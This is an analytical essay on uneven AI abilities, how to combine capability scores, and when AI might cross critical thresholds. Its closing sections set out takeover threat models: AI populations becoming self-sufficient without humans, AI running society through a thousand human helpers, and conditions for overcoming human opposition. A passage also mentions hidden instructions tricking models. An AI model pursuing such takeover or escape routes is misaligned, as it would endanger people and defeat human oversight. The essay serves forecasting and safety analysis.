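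Morris and colleagues propose a measure that includes the peaks. For each task *i*, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Each task's *z* value is capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate the jaggedness index, *J*. *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks. It is zero if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

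The worked example uses only two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Its *J* is half the distance between the two scores, or about 1.5. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average, so *J* fell to 0.91. The newer model's abilities were more even because it had improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

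These numbers depend on which people the models are compared with. AIME contestants are strong at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the cap of 3, which would raise *J* to about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. Some of the drop in *J* also comes from the limit on test scores, since a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a *J* of about 0.5. On the ten-domain scale, unevenness increased, with the standard deviation of the domain scores rising from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. Neither comparison can settle whether AI is becoming more or less jagged.

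Averages can also hide unevenness within a domain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three clinical tests for large language models (LLMs). In one test, the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain a token. A score of 1 means the player found every token without an avoidable mistake.

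The eleven human participants scored 0.88 on the hard picture version when they had to remember their moves, and nearly 1 when they could see a record of them. Several AI models scored close to zero on that version even with the full record. The models' difficulty was mostly with pictures. When the researchers added a text description to the image, with no new information, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. On text alone, the best models matched or beat people.

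### Why AI is uneven

Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. One explanation, given in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, is that natural selection made people very good at seeing and moving, so these feel easy, but never selected for multiplying large numbers. Coey doubts that this fully explains the paradox, because AI has steadily caught up with people at recognising faces and producing language, which evolution presumably rewarded too.

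Toner looks instead at the conditions in which AI learns and works. The first is whether anyone can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and receives a reward for success. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test an answer immediately. It is much harder for business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was right. Toner also gives the everyday example of planning a child's summer, which involves comparing several camps and considering friends' plans. This doesn't take great intellect, but there is no obvious way to score the answer.

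The second is whether the relevant information can go into the model's context window. A programmer can paste in the code. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at her university. The colleague has to use several awkward computer systems, deal with some out-of-date instructions, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers email or phone. A model that learned all this might have to learn it again for another university.

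AI is also less reliable where someone is trying to make it fail. A research group can use a model that outsiders could trick, because nobody in the group wants to trick it. An army can't use that model, and neither can a company whose customers might hide instructions in a message. A model can therefore be ready for a task in one setting but unusable for the same task in another.

Toner's last source of unevenness is physical contact. Robots can already mix and test some new materials, but her husband's chemistry research involves building parts, finding out why they don't work and building others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, which would make the advice a "cognitive" task by the usual definition, but that colleague's judgement comes from decades of handling equipment.

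Two of these conditions, the setting and the need for hands, limit how people can use AI as well as what it can do, and better training may not remove them. The other two causes lie more in the models themselves.

Current models generally stop learning when their training ends. An employee who makes a mistake can avoid it the next day, but a model needs a note about the mistake in its context window. The essay *The Shape of AI* treats this lack of lasting memory as a major source of uneven abilities. It argues that the problem may be harder to solve than researchers expect, in which case AI could be superhuman in some areas and still fail at many ordinary jobs.

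The other cause is that models are weak at metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and change course. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess positions in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but most often filled it with impossible positions. Their programs had already loaded software that could have checked the positions, but the models didn't use it.

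Mineault and colleagues think AI abilities are uneven because training data is missing. People write down their conclusions far more often than the doubts and corrections that led to them, so text contains little of the process for a model to learn from. They propose training on recordings of people thinking aloud, on eye movements and on brain activity. If they are right, new kinds of data could improve several weak abilities at once, though someone would have to collect the data first.

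They also look for this weakness in long programming tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment, its 80% horizon would be about 0.3 times its 50% horizon. For models from GPT-4 onwards the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls more as the work goes on, as it would for someone who notices mistakes and learns from them.

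The difference shows on very long tasks. Suppose the success rate falls with task length along a Weibull curve, a standard form in reliability engineering. On a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon, a worker with a constant risk of failure would succeed about 0.1% of the time, a recent AI model about 3% and a person about 21%. Metacognition may not explain all of this. A group of people with very different skills would also have a low ratio, because its weaker members fail early while the others carry on.

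### The case that weak areas will fill in together

On one view, most of what people do depends on a few shared abilities. People can learn thousands of tasks largely because they can absorb what others already know, and almost every task requires this ability at close to the human level. AI would therefore seem poor at most tasks until it reached that level, and then surpass people at many of them almost at once.

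Suppose people score 100 on such an ability. Out of a hundred tasks, AI can beat them at ten with a score below 95, at another 80 with a score between 95 and 105, and at the last ten only with a score above 105. If AI gains five points a year, the number of tasks at which it beats people rises from 10 to 90 in the two years its score takes to go from 95 to 105. Someone who counts those tasks will see a sudden takeoff, even though the underlying ability is growing by the same five points a year as before.

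Test scores do largely rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI). The median correlation between the rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. The strongest single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% among 19 AI models on five benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70% on a different set, and also finds up to two smaller factors that are distinguishable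 from chance.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier analysis that found three, including reasoning and comprehension, and another that found one. The *ADELE technical blog* takes this disagreement as a sign that the method isn't yet sound for AI, since psychologists spent decades assembling a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

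Part of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes scores on unrelated tests appear correlated. Most models are also trained on overlapping internet text, and companies work on many abilities at once. A common factor could therefore reflect how much a company spent on a model rather than a single ability that makes all the others possible.

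A more serious problem is that correlations across models don't measure how those models compare with people. Imagine three models that score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 at reading clocks. Their scores in the two tasks correlate perfectly, but if people average 40 in mathematics and 95 at clocks, all three models are still extremely jagged. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, yet models still failed simple tests that people pass.

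The shared-factor view needs the stronger claim that improvement in the general factor brings the weak abilities up to the human level at about the same time as the others. In the imaginary example, the best model would need to gain another 80 points on clocks, and its mathematics score, which can rise only ten more points, couldn't predict when that would happen.

### The case that the peaks will keep sharpening

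The other forecast is that the strong abilities will keep pulling away from the weak ones. It follows from Toner's point about checking answers. Companies can use enormous amounts of computing power on reinforcement learning in mathematics and code, because every attempt produces a reliable reward. Where rewards are slow or unreliable, more computing power helps less. Coey thinks the gap is already widening, with the best performance rising continuously while the worst remains well below human level.

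Some evidence supports this. Krakauer grouped the models by period and used four benchmarks to measure the general factor in each group. That factor explained 92% of the variation in scores from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% after September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. In the later period, a second factor appeared to separate models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling facts.

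The later figure comes from only four models, however. Four models allow at most three factors, so the first would explain more than a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Scores on two of the tests were also close to the maximum, where small chance differences can determine the ranking. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers slightly firmer evidence of specialisation. Its analysis has one large general component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second are good at carrying out tasks on their own but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

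Mineault and colleagues' programming results fit this forecast better. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% time horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio of the two horizons stayed at about 0.2. The models became far less likely to make a mistake at each step, but their pattern of recovering from mistakes did not become more human. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration it found in AI progress since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

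People who expect jaggedness to fade reply that once AI can automate AI research, it can find its own weaknesses and do the research needed to remove them. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to teach itself whatever it lacked. Toner grants that this might be right, and she doesn't deny that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things.

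How far the reply succeeds depends on the kind of weakness. An automated researcher could probably fix poor clock reading in an afternoon by generating a million pictures of clocks labelled with the correct times. It couldn't do the same for business strategy, because the correct answers don't exist until companies have tried the strategies and customers have responded. But people become competent at strategy after seeing only a few examples, so AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need a million. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing" in a remark that Mitchell quotes. The two forecasts differ most over whether poor generalisation will remain a fundamental problem.

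### An observation that would separate them

A rise in overall scores fits both forecasts. So does the disappearance of a well-known weakness, because a company that hears about the weakness can train its next model to avoid it. For example, Gemini's progress on visual puzzles made its abilities more even, as the shared-factor view predicts. But the other view also predicts rapid gains on those puzzles, because a computer can check the answers.

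A better test would use tasks that most people do well, that AI does badly and that only a human judge can score. Researchers would choose the tasks in advance and keep them secret, so that no company could train on them. They would test each new generation of models and compare its scores with those of the same group of people. If shared abilities matter most, the gap should shrink on nearly all the tasks as general scores rise, and AI should pass people on most of them within a few generations. If training on checkable answers matters most, AI should keep improving at mathematics and programming while lagging behind on most of the secret tasks.

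A simpler version could look at one repair at a time. After a company trains a model to read clocks, researchers could check whether it also reads pressure gauges and bus timetables better. If it does, the training improved something general. If only its clock reading improved, each remaining weakness may need its own repair.

Lasting memory complicates the test because many tasks depend on it. If someone invents a way for models to keep learning after training, many weak areas could improve together even if earlier gains had been confined to checkable tasks. Timing would distinguish this case from the shared-factor view, under which the weak areas would have been improving alongside mathematics and programming all along. Otherwise, they would stay nearly flat for years and start to improve with the first model with lasting memory.

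## Superintelligent in aggregate versus matching every human ability

If AI's weak abilities keep lagging behind its strong ones, AI could surpass overall human performance years before it matches people at everything. Aggregate superintelligence is AI whose combined performance far exceeds that of people, although some of its abilities are still below theirs. Full human parity is AI that matches capable humans at every cognitive ability.

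An AI could be superintelligent in aggregate without matching every human ability, and vice versa. An AI that wrote most of the world's software and ran most of its laboratories could produce more than all of humanity and still be worse than a teenager at reading a clock. Conversely, a single AI that equaled a capable human at every ability, exceeded humans at none and worked at human speed would contribute about as much as one very versatile employee.

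On a small scale, AI has already outperformed people overall despite a weak area. In the two-test example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.49 standard deviations above people even though it did poorly on the visual puzzles. That lead is far too small, and based on far too few tests, to count as aggregate superintelligence.

### Why the first AI at parity would be well past it

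AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that the first machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would be much better than humans at many of them, so it might seem "very super-human" instead of human-level. This requires only that abilities reach the human level at different times and don't get worse afterwards. By the time the slowest ability reaches that level, the others may have been above it for years.

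Suppose an AI scores 20, 8, 3, 1.2 and 0.3 in five domains, where 1 is the daily output of a human expert. If all five scores grow at the same rate, they will be about 67, 27, 10, 4 and 1 when the weakest reaches 1. Even if developers improve only the weakest domain and the others don't change, the scores will be 20, 8, 3, 1.2 and 1. Coey concludes that judging AI by its worst ability gives a late warning, though it looks cautious, because average performance will be far above human level by the time the worst ability catches up.

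The size of AI's lead in a domain depends on how far performance can rise above the human level. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, notes that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers but by much less at chess, where they mostly choose openings that people have used for decades. The possible lead may be smaller still in complex, open-ended work, though the essay leaves this uncertain. It describes a stage, lasting years or even decades, in which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically important tasks. This stage can occur only if performance can't rise far above the human level or if AI improves unusually evenly across domains. It never occurs in the five-domain example, because the AI is already far ahead in some domains while it is still behind in another.

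AI might also become superintelligent in aggregate without ever matching every human ability. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick discusses the view of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI's abilities to grow until even the weakest exceed those of people. On that view, an AI that is worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks could still do it better than any human, so the relative weakness would hardly matter. Mollick replies that some gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, may never fully close.

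### Four ways to combine the same scores

Whether the five-domain AI is superhuman in aggregate depends on both its scores and the rule for combining them. One option is the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. Another is the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of 1/score, and the minimum is the lowest score.

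| Rule | Original scores | Best score raised from 20 to 200 | Human expert does the weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.5 | 42.5 | 6.6 |
| Geometric mean | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.07 | 1.08 | 2.1 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Depending on how its abilities are averaged, the same AI is 6.5 times as good as an expert, barely better, or much worse, and each way of averaging is right for some kinds of work. An enormous improvement in its best domain raises the arithmetic mean a lot but barely changes the harmonic mean.

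The arithmetic mean suits separate jobs whose results add up. If the AI spends a day on each of five unrelated jobs, it produces 32.5 units of work, while experts in those jobs would produce five in the same time. Its poor result in one job doesn't reduce its output in the others. Sometimes only the best score counts. Coey's example is science where answers are easy to check, because a single correct proof settles the question whatever else the AI gets wrong.

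In other kinds of work the effects multiply, and the geometric mean fits better. Second Thoughts describes a weak programmer who makes a plan with twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Coey's model of production also multiplies the scores for each task. The five scores multiply to about 173, the same as for an AI that scored 2.8 in every domain.

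The harmonic mean suits a project whose stages follow one another. If an expert needs one day for each of five stages, the AI needs about 4.7 days in total and spends 3.3 of them on the stage it does worst. Making the AI ten times better at its best stage saves about an hour, while handing its worst stage to a human expert saves more than two days.

When the stages run at the same time, as on an assembly line, the slowest one sets the pace and the minimum is the right rule. The minimum rule also fits work in which one failure can ruin everything. Coey's example is chatbot safety, where a single conversation that triggers a psychosis can have terrible consequences. An AI that works alone through a chain of tasks comes close to this case. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time at each of four steps and 30% at the fifth, it completes the chain just under 30% of the time. Mollick assumes the minimum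 rule when he says that "a system is only as functional as its worst components", but that rule is too strict for work that people can divide up.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all four rules on one scale. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness.

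Fourati applied the formula to the ten-domain profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58%, its geometric mean 16% and its harmonic mean 0%, because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. To avoid relying on one value of *p*, Fourati averaged the results for values from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on the value used in place of zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a millionth of the full score. With a thousandth instead, GPT-5 would get about 31%. A real improvement in memory would have a larger effect. If GPT-5 scored 30% for storing memories and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would be about 55%. None of these figures can show aggregate superintelligence, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult.

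A rule for combining scores also needs weights. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a stated mix of tasks and a stated budget of time, computing power and other resources. If the weakest domain makes up half of the work in the five-stage project and the other four share the rest equally, the harmonic mean falls from 1.07 to about 0.55, so the AI is slower than the expert. With the same abilities, the AI is about 2.5 times as fast as the expert if the weakest domain makes up only 2% of the work.

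Majumdar also distinguishes average performance from the level a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. With five equally common domains, the AI averages 6.5, but the level it reaches on at least 80% of tasks is 1.2, and on at least 90% it is 0.3. Whether AI beats people at "virtually all" tasks therefore depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "virtually all".

### Superhuman compared with whom

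Both definitions also require choosing which people to compare AI with. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that people differ too much at any kind of mental work for there to be a single human level. If an ordinary adult scored 0.2 in each of the five domains, the AI's scores relative to that adult would be 100, 40, 15, 6 and 1.5. The AI would have passed full parity with ordinary adults but still be well short of parity with experts.

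Genewein and colleagues set a low standard for AGI and a very high one for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AGI, by their definition, matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It can still have gaps, so it could arrive well before AI matches humans at everything. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. An ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do or care about. Above ASI they place universal AI, a theoretical limit that no computer can reach but that better and better systems can approach.

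One illustrative standard for ASI is that it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means doing better in one year than 200,000 person-years of human work.

The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010, so better tools can't raise the human standard. Without a cutoff before modern AI, people could, in the extreme case, match any ASI by building one and using it.

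Their definitions draw on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Strengths can make up for weaknesses in an average, but not when an ASI must win at virtually all tasks. The five-domain AI could have a very high average and still not be an ASI, because it is below experts in a fifth of the domains. ASI in this sense is therefore much closer to full parity, with an enormous margin added, than to aggregate superintelligence.

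Genewein and colleagues consider another definition, under which AI is superintelligent once help from a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. Chess engines pass this test at chess, since a grandmaster's advice no longer improves their play. The five-domain AI fails it, because a human expert doubles its speed on the five-stage project. Passing requires nearly matching every human ability, because people can still help as long as they do any useful part of the work better. Genewein and colleagues didn't adopt this definition. People might use AI to increase their own abilities far beyond today's, which would keep raising the standard. Even an AI that needed no help with its thinking would need people to find its results worthwhile.

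### A chess engine and a million mediocre researchers

A high average isn't enough to make a system generally intelligent. A chess engine that scored 1,000 at chess and zero in four other domains would have an arithmetic mean of 200, far above that of the five-domain AI, but we wouldn't call it generally intelligent. Genewein and colleagues exclude systems such as AlphaGo, the Go program, for this reason. Economic value isn't an adequate measure either. AI Impacts notes that a company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, which doesn't make the microscope superhuman in any interesting sense.

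Aggregate superintelligence therefore needs breadth as well as a high combined score. One way to require breadth is to cap how much a single domain can contribute, as Morris and colleagues do at three standard deviations. If the chess engine gets +3 for chess and −3 in each of the other four domains, its average is −1.8.

A million fast copies of a mediocre researcher are harder to classify. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and the Effective Altruism Forum has a reference page on each. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as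 a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

The million researchers have numbers and speed but no better ideas. Bostrom observes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and if a whole mind sped up as much, it could do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

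How much running many copies of an AI researcher achieves depends on the problem. If each copy has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding a certain proof, and a computer can check the results, a million independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Real attempts would be less independent, because copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, and this lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. If the proof needs an idea that the AI researcher could never have, a million copies won't find it.

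Second Thoughts gives Einstein's general theory of relativity as a possible example of such an idea. Physicists didn't need it to explain the observations of the time, and without Einstein it might have come much later. The essay argues that there is probably a limit to how much adding copies would help, even if every copy were an Einstein, because many of them would end up doing routine work or waiting for experiments. It also argues that AI teams would likely have advantages over equally intelligent people. They don't get tired, they could perhaps share memories directly, and they can copy any member whose special knowledge the others are waiting for.

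The copies could thus be far better than humanity at searching, testing and other work that divides into many parts, but no better than one mediocre researcher at work that depends on a single great insight. If they know only one field, they could transform it but would still lack the breadth that Bostrom requires of a collective superintelligence.

### People as gap-fillers

An AI company could hire people for whatever its AI does badly. In Coey's model, if dividing up the work takes little effort, each task goes to a human or the AI, whichever does it better. Uneven abilities then slow the work much less. In the five-domain example, adding one human expert raises the combined speed from 1.07 to 2.1 times that of experts working without AI.

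Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and supporting software, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence shows. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations and finished in two days what the researchers estimated would take one person about 12 years. It was also more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Although these gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, someone who knew how such research works still had to handle them.

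Gap-filling is limited because some jobs don't divide neatly into tasks, so an employer has to give the whole job to a person or to an AI. If the stages that the five-domain AI does best and worst can't be separated, the fastest arrangement is for a human to do both, and the project goes only 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs to make them easier to divide, because the gains may be large.

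Someone also has to know when to hand over. The consultants who used GPT-4 on a business case outside its abilities did worse than those without it. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's suggestion that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, though it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted. An AI that could predict its own failures would remove much of this difficulty.

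Even if the AI did the other four stages instantly, the human stage would still take a day, so the project could go at most five times as fast as it would without AI. The supply of people is also a limit, because a company that wanted to finish a million projects a day would need a million people for that stage. Human help can therefore make AI much more productive, but the number of people can't grow as fast as the number of AI copies.

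Improving an AI's weakest ability can speed up a project much more than having people do that part of the work. If the AI's weakest score rises from 0.3 to 3, its speed on the project goes from 1.07 to about 3 times that of the experts, without any human help. Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Poor image generation held back AI-made presentations, for example. Once Google's Nano Banana Pro produced images with readable, correctly spelled text, other software could use it to make whole slide decks. Mollick expects progress to come in sudden jumps like this as AI companies remove one obstacle after another. Some obstacles lie outside AI. Better AI can suggest more drugs, but trials still need patients and time.

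Whether to call such a company superintelligent depends on why the question matters. Its employees' work counts if the concern is how much the company can produce or how quickly it can outcompete others, but not if the concern is whether AI could carry on without human cooperation. Without the employees, the five-domain AI would be only 7% faster than the experts on the project, even though the company that owned it had been more than twice as fast.

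### An expert in every field

An AI with exactly an expert's skill in every field would score 1 in all five domains, and therefore 1 under all four rules. Genewein and colleagues would still count it as a kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI, because no person is an expert in everything.

Someone who is an expert in one domain and a tenth as good in the other four would need 41 days for the five-stage project, which the AI could do in five. A team of five experts could also finish in five days, if its members lost no time explaining things to one another. So the AI is far beyond any individual without being far beyond an organisation. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, language models already had broader general knowledge than any living person by early 2023.

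The effects of AI matching every human ability depend on how much it costs to run. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does regardless of cost from AI that can do it for about what a human costs. At $10 billion a year, an AI expert might make important discoveries or cause serious harm, but it wouldn't replace many employees. If its cost fell by a factor of four each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI task, it would take more than eight years to reach $100,000. A company could then run thousands of experts in every field, and their numbers would make them superintelligent in aggregate.

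### Adaptation instead of human level

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human-level generality is the wrong goal. They argue that people aren't general, because evolution made them good at a limited set of tasks and they barely notice the tasks they can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better.

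Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

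One proposal is to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans can't. The measure would be how quickly it learns a new task. For example, an AI that scores 0.9 in its weakest domain and can't improve would do better on a test of present abilities than one that scores 0.3 but can learn to score 1 in a week. After that week, the second AI would be closer to human parity.

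Considering how quickly an AI can learn is a useful correction to any list of gaps in its abilities, because a gap that closes in a week hardly limits anyone. But an AI may learn programming in a day and take years to learn business strategy. Its learning speeds would then be as uneven as its abilities, and we would still need a rule for combining them and deciding which tasks are important.

Toner would rather stop using "AGI" for a single milestone, because she expects uneven progress to mean that AI meets the various definitions at very different times. By early 2026, some serious observers had already declared that AGI existed, while others thought it was at least a decade away. She suggests naming the particular ability that would change the world and explaining why it would. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, and AI that no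 longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else. An AI that couldn't repair a power station could fully automate AI research but would still need people.

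## How uneven abilities move the date of the critical threshold

At least four critical thresholds matter in forecasts of takeoff. AI research could start to sustain its own acceleration. A population of AI systems could become able to survive without people. AI could become powerful enough to overcome human opposition. And a single skill, such as breaking into computer networks, could become dangerous by itself. If all its abilities improved together, AI might cross these thresholds at about the same time. With uneven abilities, it could cross them years apart, because one strong ability is enough to cross some of them and one weak ability can delay others.

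### Thresholds that need only some abilities

The simplest case is a threshold that depends on a single dangerous skill, because an AI can reach it with its strongest ability alone. An AI that could find and exploit flaws in a hospital's computers would be a threat even if it couldn't read a clock. A criminal could make up for many of its gaps, for example by choosing the hospital and collecting the ransom. Weakness elsewhere can even add to the danger. Coey worries about AI that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at judging the asker's intentions.

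Self-sustaining AI research needs more abilities, though far from all of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI that automates AI research and development (R&D) would set off a software intelligence explosion. That AI would have to write code, run experiments and interpret the results, but it wouldn't need to handle physical objects. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. If AI can barely automate one indispensable task, that task could hold up all the others.

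How much a weak task matters also depends on how much automation the threshold requires. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three levels by what would happen to the work if people or the AI were removed. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when removing people would cut output by less than 100%. Farming falls short of this level, because tractors would stand idle without people and output would fall by 100%. AI reaches "parity" when removing it would slow the work more than removing people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner only hinders the computer.

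When AI reaches adequacy depends on its weakest ability, because one indispensable task that it can't do at all stops the work. Cotra suspects that today's AI agents, left alone with a company's research, would get stuck within weeks. Parity depends on AI's total contribution, so it is much easier to reach than full human parity. Cotra expects people to still be better at many important research tasks when AI reaches parity. Supremacy again depends on AI's weak abilities, because it requires that people have nothing left to offer that justifies involving them.

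She expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy only one more, because she expects progress to be much faster after parity. People may not notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

### Surviving without people

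Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their chips, robots, factories and power plants that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the population would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually it would need new science to replace materials that ran out.

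AI's weakest ability delays this threshold, even if that ability is only repairing power stations. The date also depends on deployment, because people might keep running the power stations even if AI could do it. Cotra doubts that this would add more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

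In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated this forecast. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and other robots, put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Much of their disagreement is about which ability will arrive last. Lee's first candidate is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up fragile things without crushing them. His second is durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He thinks getting from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots would take ten to twenty years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that most of today's humanoid robots can't do much useful work and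 customers mostly buy them for research or marketing.

Cotra thinks the AI that controls these robots limits them more than their hardware does. If she's right, the gap in physical abilities could close quickly once that AI improves. If Lee is right, closing it would also require better hardware.

Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

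Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest. If the AIs need a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Self-driving cars show how hard it is to predict when machines will be able to do the rest. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could say when it would handle 99.99%.

The number of people an AI population still needs may therefore be more useful than a single date. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions. She asked Lee about a later stage in which a thousand untrained people would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, but he agreed that AI could run a society through human bodies at least a decade before robots could replace them. The difference matters because an AI might find a thousand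 willing or frightened helpers but could hardly find ten million.

A strong ability could also make a weak one unnecessary. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. AI could then become self-sufficient without ever having dexterous robots.

### Overcoming human opposition

AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra finds it plausible that AI could control the world while people still did physical work for it. It would need to be self-sufficient only before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would shut down without their work.

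Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a fast catastrophe as a chain of conditions that must all hold. A superintelligent AI must exist, have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and then misuse that control.

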